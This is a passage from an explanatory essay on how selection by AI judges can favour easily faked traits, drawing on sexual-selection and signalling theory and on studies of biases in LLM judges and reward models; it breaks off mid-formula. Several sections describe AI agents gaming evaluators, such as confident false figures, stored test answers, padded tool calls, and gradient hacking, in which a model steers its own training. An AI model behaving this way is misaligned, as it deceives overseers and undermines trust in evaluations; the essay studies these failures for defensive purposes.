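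Without the feedback, selection doesn't accelerate, but selection by a judge can also lack anything that limits the trait. Predators limit the peacock's tail because it makes him easier to catch, whatever peahens think of it. In the market-report example, a false figure harms the company's customers, but it slows the spread of a confident tone only if it lowers the judge's score or stops the candidate from being copied. A program that crashes or a report that exceeds a length limit is penalized in this way, but a confident mistake that the judge misses is not, so the trait may keep spreading even when it harms the intended quality.

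Mating preferences also have drawbacks for animals. Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones (2022), in *The evolution of mating preferences for genetic attractiveness and quality*, simulated females who had fewer offspring if they spent more effort comparing males. When the ornaments carried no information about quality, females largely stopped searching once the parameter for this penalty passed 0.0001, and the ornaments stayed small. When ornaments did depend on quality, females kept searching at penalties a hundred times higher. When both kinds of ornament were present, the uninformative ones grew too, because the informative ones kept females comparing males. A fixed judge faces no such penalty, but developers may keep it because most of its criteria work well, and its biases then continue to affect selection too.

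Directional selection ends when candidates no longer differ in ways they can inherit, when a trait's disadvantages match its advantages, or when the judge stops responding to the trait. In MADE, for instance, a requirement no longer affects selection once every candidate meets it. Pairwise comparison can prolong selection. A judge that always picks the firmer of two reports will keep selecting for firmness after a judge scoring from 1 to 10 has given every report a 10.

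*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models evolution in which people set the fitness function and AI systems design their successors. Average fitness need not rise, because a program may design worse successors. But Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some minimum chance of leaving a copy that will only ever copy itself, average fitness converges on the highest fitness of any reachable program. Average usefulness then converges on the expected usefulness of programs with that fitness, provided that usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and is never catastrophically low. If a judge's score determines fitness, the eventual average usefulness therefore depends on how useful the judge's highest-scoring candidates actually are.

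### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, and nobody has measured them in a real system. Suppose the judge's score for a market report is

score = quality + 0.5 × confidence + noise,

where confidence is the judge-exploiting trait. Quality and confidence each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The top fifth of candidates survive, and their copies inherit quality and confidence in full.

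The Price equation, which Harris derives as a step towards his own model, gives the change in the average of any trait z:

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + the average change in z between parent and offspring,

where f is fitness and f̄ its average. With full inheritance the second term is zero. When a fifth of the candidates survive, f/f̄ is 5 for survivors and 0 for the rest, and the covariance is simply the survivors' average minus the average of the whole population.

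If scores follow a bell curve, the average score of the top fifth is 1.4 standard deviations above the population's average. Each component rises according to its covariance with the score:

gain = 1.4 × Cov(component, score) / standard deviation of the score.

The variance of the score is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so its standard deviation is about 1.225. Quality rises by 1.4 × 1 / 1.225, or 1.14, in one generation, and confidence rises by 1.4 × 0.5 / 1.225, or 0.57. Selection by the biased judge makes the reports both better and more confident. Harris likewise concludes that when AI systems gain fitness partly from capability and partly from deceiving their evaluators, selection favours both traits.

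Now suppose the variance in quality has fallen to 0.04 while the variance in confidence is still 1. Selection alone would use up variation in both, so this assumes rewriting keeps producing new tones but rarely produces a better way of checking figures. The score's standard deviation is about 0.735, and the gains per generation are very different.

| Variance in quality | Gain in quality | Gain in confidence | Gain in average score | Share of score gain from quality |
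|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 80% |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 14% |

The gain in average score leaves out the survivors' lucky noise, which their copies don't inherit. In the second row, a developer who watches only the score would see steady progress, although quality has almost stopped improving.

Confidence rises faster in the second row only because it now accounts for more of the difference between candidates. This isn't a runaway, since the judge's weight on confidence is still 0.5. With these variances, confidence can't gain more than 0.99 per generation, even if the variance in quality falls to zero.

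Quality falls only if its covariance with the score is negative. If r is the correlation between quality and confidence, that covariance is 0.04 + 0.1r in the second row, which is negative only when r is below −0.4. In the first row, r would have to be below −2, which is impossible. Selection creates some negative correlation by itself, because a candidate that is weak in one trait can survive by being strong in the other, but one round in the second row lowers r only from 0 to about −0.2. A stronger negative correlation would need a real trade-off between quality and confidence, which a strict length limit could create if firm phrases took up the space that careful reports use for sources and caveats.

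The example also leaves out the second term of the Price equation. That term is positive for confidence if the judge's comments, as in MADE, lead the rewriting model to adopt a firmer tone, so confidence can rise even when all the parents are equally confident.

### What would restore the feedback

Developers could recreate the missing link between trait and preference by retraining the judge after each round, using the winning reports as examples of good work. If the winners are a little more confident than the previous generation, the judge learns to favor more confident reports, and the next winners are more confident again.

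Lande's condition applies here with λ in place of B/G, where λ is the amount by which the judge's preference for confidence grows when the candidates' average confidence rises by one unit. The process runs away if λb > c. Among animals, mating itself links the preference to the trait, but here the link depends on how developers choose the training data. Rewriting a rubric after reading the winning reports could also create the link. So could using one model both to write and to judge, and training it on its own winning reports. Retraining the judge on reports whose figures someone has checked would not, because a confident report with wrong figures would count as a bad example.

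Kamo's bird-recognition networks offer some support, because signals became more exaggerated when each new network learned from the last winner.

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, simulated a more extreme case, in which the standard depends entirely on the current candidates. Each of 60 simulated agents had 12 genes and received a score of

g × true fitness + (1 − g) × conformity,

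where conformity measures agreement with the rest of the population. With g at zero, the population converged on a consensus that performed badly. Gilestro notes that this failure follows from the design, since a rule that scores agreement will produce agreement. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how often real systems fail in this way. It also differs from Fisher's runaway, because the agents became more alike without any trait growing more and more extreme.

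### Whether a runaway resembles gradient hacking

Ryan Kidd (2022) asked in *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* whether runaway selection resembles a learner that shapes its own training. Gradient descent trains a neural network by making many small changes to its weights, each intended to reduce its error. The post *Gradient hacking* uses that term for a model with its own goals that deliberately behaves in ways that make gradient descent change it in a particular direction. For example, a model might perform worse whenever training starts to change its goals.

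Kidd says no, because no agent chooses the peacock's tail as a target or enforces the preference for it. He does see similarities. Tail size gives quick feedback about which males are fit, and once females rely on it, their choices hide the survival advantages that smaller tails would have. He also notes that gradient descent has no population of competing individuals, although genetic algorithms may have something similar. Evolutionary search over prompts and programs does have one.

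In the comments on *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?*, one reader objects that runaway selection makes no sense. Suppose a trait is best for survival at 0, but most females prefer males at 0.5. A female who wants attractive sons should choose a male at 0.5, and one who also wants them to survive should choose a male between 0 and 0.5. This negative feedback should make preferences drift back towards 0. Kidd replies that a higher value might still indicate fitness among surviving males, or that the preference might have enough momentum to overshoot for a few generations.

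Lande's model gives a more direct answer. The reader assumes that preferences evolve towards whatever serves a female best, but in the basic model they don't affect how many offspring she has, and they change because they are genetically linked to the ornament. The reader also assumes that females have a favourite value, the type of preference that Hall and colleagues found least likely to produce a runaway. The objection is stronger when being choosy lowers a female's fitness. Mead and Arnold report that this can reduce the line of equilibria to a single point, sometimes with no preference and no exaggerated ornament, though a runaway remains possible in some of these models.

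A fixed judge's preferences do not change as candidates evolve. If it scores reports of about 500 words highest, candidates will approach that length and stay there. If it always scores more confident reports higher, that preference will not strengthen as candidates become more confident. A candidate can raise its own score, but it cannot change how the judge scores its descendants. Once developers retrain the judge on the winners, candidates do affect later selection, even without goals or plans. Kidd similarly suggests that something close to gradient hacking might not require an agent.

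A fixed judge does not prevent every kind of gradient hacking. Kidd also describes a learner that steers its training by choosing which situations it experiences. A model in training writes the answers that the judge scores, so it could in principle avoid answers that would lead to an unwanted change.

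## When signals stay honest

A confident tone is good evidence of accuracy only until inaccurate agents copy it. Biologists study a similar problem in animal courtship, where a weak male would gain by producing a strong male's display but often doesn't. Their explanations for this help predict which features of an agent's work will still be good evidence after many rounds of selection.

### The handicap principle

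Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed that a peacock's train attracts peahens because it endangers the peacock. The train makes him easier to see and slower to escape, so a male who survives with a long one has passed a test, and a longer train is a harder test. A peahen would do better with an equally healthy male who had no train, but she couldn't tell that he was healthy, so she accepts a burdened mate in return for more certainty about his quality.

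Zahavi offered the handicap principle as an alternative to Fisher's runaway. Females usually judge males on several features, such as voice, colour and movement. If one feature stopped reflecting quality, females who kept following it would end up with worse mates than females who relied on the others. A burden that weak males cannot survive prevents bluffing even without a genetic link between ornament and quality. Such a link would not prevent bluffing, because it can change. Zahavi presented his examples as illustrations, not proof. In later work he argued that signals must be wasteful to be reliable, and that the handicap principle explains all animal signals.

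### Grafen's model

Most biologists doubted the idea until Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, turned it into a mathematical game. Each male has a quality q that females cannot see, and he chooses a level of advertising a. Females use a to form an estimate p of his quality. His fitness is w(a, p, q). Let w₁ be the change in fitness when a rises slightly and w₂ the change when p rises slightly. Grafen assumed that

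w₁ < 0, w₂ > 0, and w₁/w₂ increases with q.

In words, advertising lowers a male's fitness and a higher estimate of his quality raises it. The ratio is negative, so its increase with q means that extra advertising reduces fitness less for better males, relative to what they gain from a higher estimate. Grafen showed that these conditions allow a stable state in which better males advertise more and females estimate every male's quality correctly. Conversely, he proved that if males gain from higher estimates, and better males advertise more in a stable state, then the advertising must be honest, must reduce fitness, and must reduce it more for worse males.

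In his worked example, fitness is pʳqᵃ. A male's chance of survival is q before he advertises and qᵃ afterwards, and his number of mates is proportional to pʳ. Suppose r is 3 and the worst male has a q of 0.2 and advertises at the minimum level of 1. The stable level of advertising for any other male is then

a = 1 − 3 ln(ln q / ln 0.2).

A male with a q of 0.8 advertises at about 6.9, which lowers his chance of survival from 80% to 21%, barely above the worst male's 20%. For a male with a q of 0.5, advertising lowers it to 9%. But the best male gets 64 times as many mates as the worst. A biologist who compared only survival would find that it neither rises nor falls steadily with ornament size, even though the ornament reveals quality exactly.

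Honesty depends as much on the females' behaviour as on the fitness males lose by signalling. In Grafen's model, females lose fitness whenever they misjudge a male's quality, so in the stable state they judge it correctly and would not use a signal that misled them. A fixed judge keeps using its rule even when its estimates are wrong.

### Why cheating has to cost more than it gains

Grafen concluded that males signal in this way because it is costly. In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) reply that he misread his own model. They trace the model to a different idea that Zahavi published in 1977, in which males adjust their displays to what they can sustain. Males in the model waste nothing, because each advertises at the level that gives him the highest fitness. A weak male advertises less because advertising more would lower his fitness.

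In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) develop this idea into what they call signalling trade-off theory. A trade-off means that having more of one thing, such as matings, requires having less of another, such as survival. They argue that signals stay honest when signallers of different quality face different trade-offs, regardless of how much fitness an honest signaller loses by signalling.

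The condition is easiest to see with two types. Let B be what a strong signaller gains when the receiver treats it as strong, and let C be the extra cost to it of sending the strong signal. Let b and c be the same amounts for a weak signaller. Only strong signallers send the signal if

C < B and c > b.

Suppose both types gain 5 from a favourable response.

| Cost to strong (C) | Cost to weak (c) | Who sends the signal | Receiver can tell them apart |
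|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Strong only | Yes |
| 0 | 8 | Strong only | Yes |
| −1 | 8 | Strong only | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Both | No |
| 8 | 8 | Neither | No |

When C is 0 and c is 8, nobody incurs a cost, because strong signallers can signal at no cost and weak ones do not signal. When C is −1, strong signallers benefit from signalling even before the receiver responds. When both costs are 8, the signal is as costly as any in the table, but it is useless. A cost to honest signallers is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

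The two types can also differ in what they gain, as in Godfray's model of chicks begging for food. If a meal is worth 5 to a hungry chick and 2 to a full one, and either loses 3 by begging, only the hungry chick begs.

In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) extend the result to signals that vary continuously. They combine a signaller's benefit with a trade-off function and expand that function as a series around the honest signal. The constant term is the fitness an honest signaller loses by signalling. Stability restricts only the next two terms, which describe how fitness changes as the signaller moves away from honesty. The constant can therefore be positive, zero or negative without affecting whether honesty lasts.

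An experiment with people supports the theory. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) randomly paired signallers with receivers and made each signaller high or low quality. The signaller sent a strong or weak request for a resource, and the receiver granted or refused it. Depending on the version, a strong request cost high-quality signallers money, cost them nothing or earned them money, and changing signals carried no penalty, the same penalty for everyone or a heavier one for low-quality signallers. Signalling was honest whenever low-quality signallers faced the heavier penalty, and costly signals without that difference were not honest. Because the experimenters built the theory's assumptions into the payments, the result shows that people respond to such incentives, but not that animal signals evolved through them.

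The theory also predicts when signals will mislead. If an edible butterfly and a toxic one give up the same amount to produce a wing pattern, both can produce it, and predators cannot rely on it as a sign of toxicity. Animals close to death have little to lose in future survival, so they should put more into courtship than their condition justifies. Many studies, though not all, find that they do.

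### The defence of costly signalling

Some biologists, including Grafen, still prefer the older name. In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) accept that an animal can signal honestly while losing almost nothing by it. They keep the name because they think all such signals stay honest for the same reason, which is that a faker would lose more than it gained.

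Biernaskie and colleagues' model starts with a trait that is already larger in better males for some other reason, as tail length might be if it helps a bird to fly. Each male has a best size for the trait when no female is watching, and he loses fitness as he moves away from it. A weak male who copies a strong one moves further from his own best size, so he loses more fitness. Let β be the increase in best size for each unit of quality. If β is large, copying greatly reduces a weak male's fitness, and strong males need little exaggeration to stand out. With the model's other parameters set to 1, the exaggeration approaches 1/β as quality rises, so it is at most half a unit when β is 2 and two units when β is 0.5. Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that barn swallows' tails may have started with a large β and peacocks' trains with a small one.

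Számadó and colleagues object that the name "costly signalling" describes only half of a trade-off. They also blame it for decades of research that measured the costs of signalling for honest animals, which cannot show whether cheating would benefit an animal. This is a good reason to change what researchers measure, but they agree with Biernaskie and colleagues that honesty requires extra signalling to cost weak signallers more or benefit them less. Biernaskie and colleagues do not rely on Zahavi's claim that waste itself makes a signal reliable. The disagreement therefore makes little difference to what the theory predicts for a model judge.

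### What a weak agent can fake

For a candidate under selection, a cost is anything that lowers its chance of being kept. An instruction to write confidently, at length or with tidy headings works about as well for an agent that invents figures as for one that checks them. The costs C and c are both close to zero, and both agents receive the judge's extra marks. A confident tone may be good evidence of care in the first generation, if careful agents happen to write more confidently. Selection should then spread the tone to careless agents until it no longer distinguishes them from careful ones. Krakauer and Johnstone's simulated receivers evolved to ignore such signals, but a fixed judge keeps awarding the marks.

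A test suite runs automatic checks on a program, so an agent cannot make a broken program pass by changing its tone. It can either repair the program, which is a real improvement, or exploit a gap in the tests, for example by storing the expected answers. Storing answers is easy for an agent that can read the tests, so passing is strong evidence of a working program only if the suite includes cases the agent has not seen.

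How hard a feature is to fake therefore depends partly on what the judge can check. A candidate can invent a citation without penalty if the judge cannot open the source, but it may be eliminated if the judge looks the citation up. A judge that has to solve a problem before grading answers to it should also be harder to mislead with a wrong answer.

Confidence can even become informative if agents attach a probability to each forecast and are penalized after someone checks what happened. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it didn't. For example, a strong agent might be right 95% of the time and a weak one 60% of the time.

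| Agent | Average penalty if it states 95% | Average penalty if it states 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (right 95% of the time) | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Weak (right 60% of the time) | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Stating 95% instead of 60% raises the weak agent's penalty by 0.12 and lowers the strong agent's by the same amount. The check works only if the weak agent's added penalty outweighs the judge's bias. If the judge gives a bonus of 0.05 for stating 95%, the weak agent still loses by copying the strong one, but if the bonus is 0.2, it gains.

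A signal can also become uninformative if it has a maximum level. Biernaskie and colleagues point out that when a range of signallers can reach that maximum, receivers cannot tell them apart. Similarly, a test suite that every surviving agent passes does not distinguish between those agents.

### Job applications before and after cheap AI writing

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence described the same kind of signalling among job applicants. Workers can signal ability by doing something that takes effort, as long as it is easier for more able workers. A letter tailored to a particular job could work this way, but language models suddenly made such letters easy for everyone to write.

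In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the effect on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They compared applications before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023, the website added its own tool for writing applications.

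They used a language model to score how well each letter fitted the job, from 0 to 18. The score covered nine criteria, including whether the applicant had read the details and understood the task. The five criteria about tailoring counted double, and a letter scored zero on them if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. The website's records showed how long most applicants took to apply after opening the job post. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half.

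In that earlier period, a given worker wrote better letters when they spent more time on them, and workers who spent more time were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A letter one standard deviation better raised an applicant's chance of being hired by as much as asking for $25.67 less. In applications after March 2024, the equivalent was $14.85, a fall of 42%. The increase in the chance of being hired from a letter three points better also fell, from 30–40% to about 10%.

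These figures show how much employers relied on the letters, but the link between letters and later performance is a better measure of how much information the letters contained. Before ChatGPT, each extra point on a hired worker's letter was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with five stars. In the later sample the estimate was almost exactly zero, with a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point. Galdin and Silbert could measure performance only for workers who got the job, which probably makes the letters look less informative than they were among all applicants.

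The letters' scores varied more than before (a standard deviation of 4.63, up from 2.96), but the differences no longer helped employers predict performance. Letters written with the website's tool averaged 11.88 points, compared with 5.16 for letters written before ChatGPT. Among the letters written with the tool, those that took more time tended to score lower.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without informative letters, leaving employers to rely on price and visible details such as reputation. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Visible details explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, and more able workers tended to need higher pay, so they were hired less often when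 price mattered more. The simulation removes all of the letters' information and holds everything else fixed. It does not measure whom employers hired after ChatGPT appeared.

Other studies also find that AI writing makes applications less informative. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters most, as one would expect if the models mainly make faking easier. These improvements did not lead to more interviews, because most were in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. Columbia Business School describes experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues in which generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less skilled ones by only 4–9%.

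The receivers in these studies are people, not model judges. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to measure the letters, but employers decided whom to hire, and they gave the letters less weight as AI writing spread. A fixed judge that valued tailored letters in 2022 would have kept giving them full credit. About 14% of the later applications used the website's tool, and such a judge would have favoured those applicants whether or not they were better at the job. The study is good evidence that a signal becomes less informative when it becomes easy to fake, but its estimates of who gets hired do not apply to a judge that cannot adjust.

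## Measured biases of model judges

If a fixed judge gives extra marks for an easily added feature, it will keep giving them, so it matters which features earn marks and how many. Researchers measure this by changing one feature in a copy of an answer and comparing the judge's verdicts on the two versions.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, give a formula for reward models. The bias towards a feature A is

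R(A) = the average of R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀),

where x is a user's request, y₁ is an answer with the feature, y₀ is the same answer without it, and R is the reward model's score. A judge that only compares answers gives no score to subtract, so for such a judge they use the share of pairs in which it picks the version with the feature. A share of 50% means no bias.

### Changing one feature at a time

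Rewriting an answer to change one trait tends to change others, so a warmer version may also be longer or less clear. Wang and colleagues have models from three different companies make the rewrites, because a bias that appears with all three is less likely to come from how one model writes. When *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for biases other than length, it leaves out pairs in which the rejected answer is more than twice as long as the preferred one. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) uses a program instead of a model to damage a good answer in a known way, for example by deleting sentences or changing numbers. To test for a length bias, the program repeats sentences at the end of the answer, so the longer copy is never the better one.

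In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) account for random changes in the verdict by sending each original pair twice and subtracting the share of verdicts that change on the repeat. If a fake citation changes 14% of verdicts and a plain repeat changes 4%, the excess is 10 percentage points.

The measured bias also depends on which answer has the added feature. A judge that rewards padding makes a mistake only when the worse answer is padded, while a judge that punishes padding makes one only when the better answer is padded. CALM, an earlier set of tests, padded only the worse answer, so a judge that punished padding looked unbiased. Lukassen and colleagues, who build on CALM, tested padding on both the better and the worse answer.

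Zheng and colleagues reported the first findings in 2023. They described judges that preferred an answer because of its position or length, or because the judge had written it. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues also found that judges favour their own text. Some of these biases have since shrunk, and at least one has reversed.

### Biases a candidate cannot trigger

Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular place, usually the first. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that swapping two answers changed between 25% and 50% of verdicts in studies from 2024 and 2025. Lukassen and colleagues found an excess of 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 points for GPT-4o, both judges from 2024, but at most 6 points for five judges from 2026.

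Small and cheap judges still show position bias. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on answers in seven languages. On a scale where 1 means always choosing the first answer and −1 means always choosing the second, the judges ranged from −0.07 for GPT-5 to +0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B, with an average of +0.14.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The last two gave almost the same verdicts when given the same pair again, so a developer who checked only for repeatability would have missed this bias.

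By contrast, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Norman and colleagues used real pairs of different answers, which are closer to the comparisons a judge makes during selection.

A candidate cannot inherit its position in a comparison. If the system chooses the order at random, position bias helps each candidate about as often as it hurts, so it acts as noise. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, the same position won in both orders in about 19% of comparisons. If those are coin tosses and the judge picks the better candidate in 80% of the rest, the better candidate wins 74% of the time instead of 80%. This slows selection but does not reward any trait. If the system always shows the current best agent first, the bias protects that agent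 from its challengers, regardless of what the agent does.

Other cues come from the judge's instructions rather than the answer. Lukassen and colleagues told judges that most people preferred one of the answers, or that a famous model had written it. Neither cue met their threshold for a bias in any of the 2026 language-model judges.

### Biases a candidate can carry

An agent can be prompted to write at length, use headings or sound certain, and its copies will do the same. Soumik measured judge bias on two such traits, formatting and length, using pairs that a fair judge should call a tie. In the first set, the two answers had the same content, but one used markdown (headings, lists and bold type) and the other was plain prose. In the second, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the answer with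 the feature, minus the share in which it picked the other.

| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown's readability probably doesn't explain why four of the five judges preferred it. Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. The four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, which is a large gap, although 30 pairs is a small sample.

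A judge's bias toward formatting can also depend on the task. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B, a widely used reward model, had almost no bias toward lists across a broad mix of requests (+0.02) but a strong one in how-to guides (+2.30). A developer who tested the judge only on general requests would miss the bias in how-to guides.

**Length.** The five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested all penalize padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favours it, although every judge was instructed to ignore length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that four of five reward models were better at recognizing the correct solution to a maths problem when it was the shorter one. Skywork-Qwen-8B, for example, chose correctly 84.9% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 71.0% when it was verbose. Selection by such a judge would favour short reports, which is a bias only if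 the people running the selection don't want them.

Studies of existing answers are harder to interpret because longer answers often contain more, and neither of the two studies described here separates the effect of length from that of content. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. For judgments of overall quality, the gap between judges and people was 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, and about zero when the lengths were similar.

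**Tone.** There is little evidence on whether model judges favor confidence. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models evaluate job interviews with the same technical content in a hedged or a confident style. Llama 70B credited 7 of 11 confident candidates with at least basic technical understanding, but only 2 of 11 hedged ones. With only 11 interviews in each style, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

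Emotional tone has had more testing. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and found that judges from 2026 react to the rewrites at least as much as judges from 2024. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none. An angry solution to a maths problem may also be less clear, so part of the reaction could be justified.

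Wang and colleagues found one example of a bias towards agreeing with the user. When users asked for support for a conspiracy theory, the reward model Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to answers that praised their vigilance as responsible scepticism. An agent can easily learn to give such praise, but a result from one reward model on one topic is weak evidence about judges in general.

**Resemblance to the judge.** Mikhailov and colleagues compared how often judges and people preferred answers from the judge's own model or its relatives. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured its relative by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The bias was largest for overall quality and naturalness and smallest for safety. Judges did not always favour models from their own family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0.

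A judge may also prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research that separates bias from real differences in quality by using tasks with checkable answers. If one model writes all the candidates, they share most of its style, so a bonus for that style mostly cancels out. The bias affects selection when candidates run on different models, or when edits bring some of them closer to the judge's style.

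Many of these biases matter most when two answers are close in quality. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In most of the tests, the added feature changed 30% of the verdicts that the model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The same bias can therefore decide more of the later rounds, when the surviving candidates are closer in quality. Emotional tone, however, changed confident verdicts too. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

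### An automated search for unknown biases

The tests above can find only the biases that someone has thought of. Wang and colleagues instead had a language model propose features. They looked for features where the reward model gave higher scores to answers with the feature, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger judge standing in for human opinion, preferred answers without it.

The search starts with ordinary answers to requests on one topic. The reward model scores them, and a language model reads the scored answers and suggests features that might explain the high scores. The system measures each suggested feature against both objectives and keeps those closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of features that no other feature beats on both. A language model then writes variations of these, and the process repeats. At the end, the remaining features have to pass statistical tests on new requests.

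Wang and colleagues ran this search on Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It found 17 possible biases across 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on the final test. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics, which began with a typing error in one of the sampled answers.

| Round | Feature | Change in reward | How often the stronger judge picks it |
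|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

This is a hidden preference of the kind Arak and Enquist predicted. The reward model has probably seen few answers with triple spacing, yet it responds to them strongly. The route to triple spacing also depended on having two objectives. The reward model gave the first two features lower scores, and they survived because the stronger judge rated them so poorly. Selection on the reward alone would probably have discarded both, although a chance edit could still have produced the spacing directly.

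The reward model also had a bias that matters more for accuracy. When users asked about plausible events that never happened, it favoured answers with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues then wrote their own broader version of this feature, adding specific false details about the event. Those details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the stronger judge preferred the answers containing them only 15.6% of the time. An agent that knows nothing about the subject can earn this bonus as easily as one that knows it well.

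Searching over five rounds found more and stronger biases than proposing the same number of features at once, but each version was run only once. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained on these rewards may never learn some of the biases, because it would rarely write anything like triple-spaced text. Experiments on the candidates themselves are needed to determine whether ordinary selection finds such features.

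### Judging records of what agents did

When a judge reads the record of an agent's actions, an easily added feature can go unnoticed in more places. KC extends the method of damaging a good example to these records, using nine kinds of damage, including a wrong value passed to a tool, a call to a tool that doesn't exist and a missing step. Another kind repeats steps without adding anything, to measure trajectory-length bias, which is a preference for longer records regardless of what the extra steps achieve. *trajectory-judge* (2026) also uses records whose correct labels are known from how they were made, so any error the judge reports in an undamaged record is a false alarm.

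KC defines these measures for agents but reports results only for written answers, from one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. The judge chose the padded copy in 3 of 40 English trials (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi trials (25%). KC's overall reliability score does not reflect this difference, because padding lowers the score only if the judge prefers padded answers more than half the time.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) measured how judges handle agents' records and found an "effort bias". On tasks that need no tool, judges often marked down a direct answer and rewarded an agent that made unnecessary tool calls. An agent's prompt can easily include an instruction to use more tools. The judges also struggled to tell an agent that repeated a failed call from one that corrected it.

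*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested whether models could find mistakes in agents' records. Models often missed badly chosen tools and malformed calls. On the longest quarter of the records, their accuracy at locating the first mistake was 11 to 22 points lower than on the whole set. An agent can therefore hide a mistake by taking more steps, although missing mistakes is not in itself a bias. If a judge also gives marks for apparent effort, a longer record can raise the score both by hiding mistakes and by looking like more work.

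### Whether error rates hold when agents change

All these figures describe a judge's errors on one set of answers. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested whether the errors stay the same when the agents change and the judge does not. The main data come from 35 public versions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent that developers have run with many language models. Each version had tried to fix the same 250 bugs in real software, and automatic tests had already shown which fixes worked. Three judges read each bug's description and the proposed fix, without running any code, and decided whether the fix solved the problem.

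The false-positive rate, here the share of failed fixes that a judge accepted, varied enormously between agents.

| Judge | Lowest rate for any agent | Median | Highest rate for any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.5% | 65.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.5% | 66.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.0% | 40.0% | 69.0% |

Some of this variation could arise because agents fail on different faults. Li therefore compared each agent's failed fixes with other agents' failed fixes for the same fault. The judges still accepted failed fixes from better agents more often. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and this adjusted measure averaged 0.82, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly. Judges accepted failed fixes from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the worse half. In a follow-up with eight versions of another coding agent,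 OpenHands, the correlation was 0.94 on the same faults.

A developer who compares versions by the judge's verdicts can therefore see progress that does not appear in the test results. When one version of mini-SWE-agent moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a high-effort setup, its success rate on the tests fell by 0.4 points. Judged by the verdicts of GPT-5 mini, the rate rose by 8.0 points, and by those of GPT-6 Sol, it rose by 9.6.

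Measuring the judge's error rates on the old version and using them to correct the new one's score made matters worse. The standard correction is

estimated success rate = (share accepted − false-positive rate) / J,

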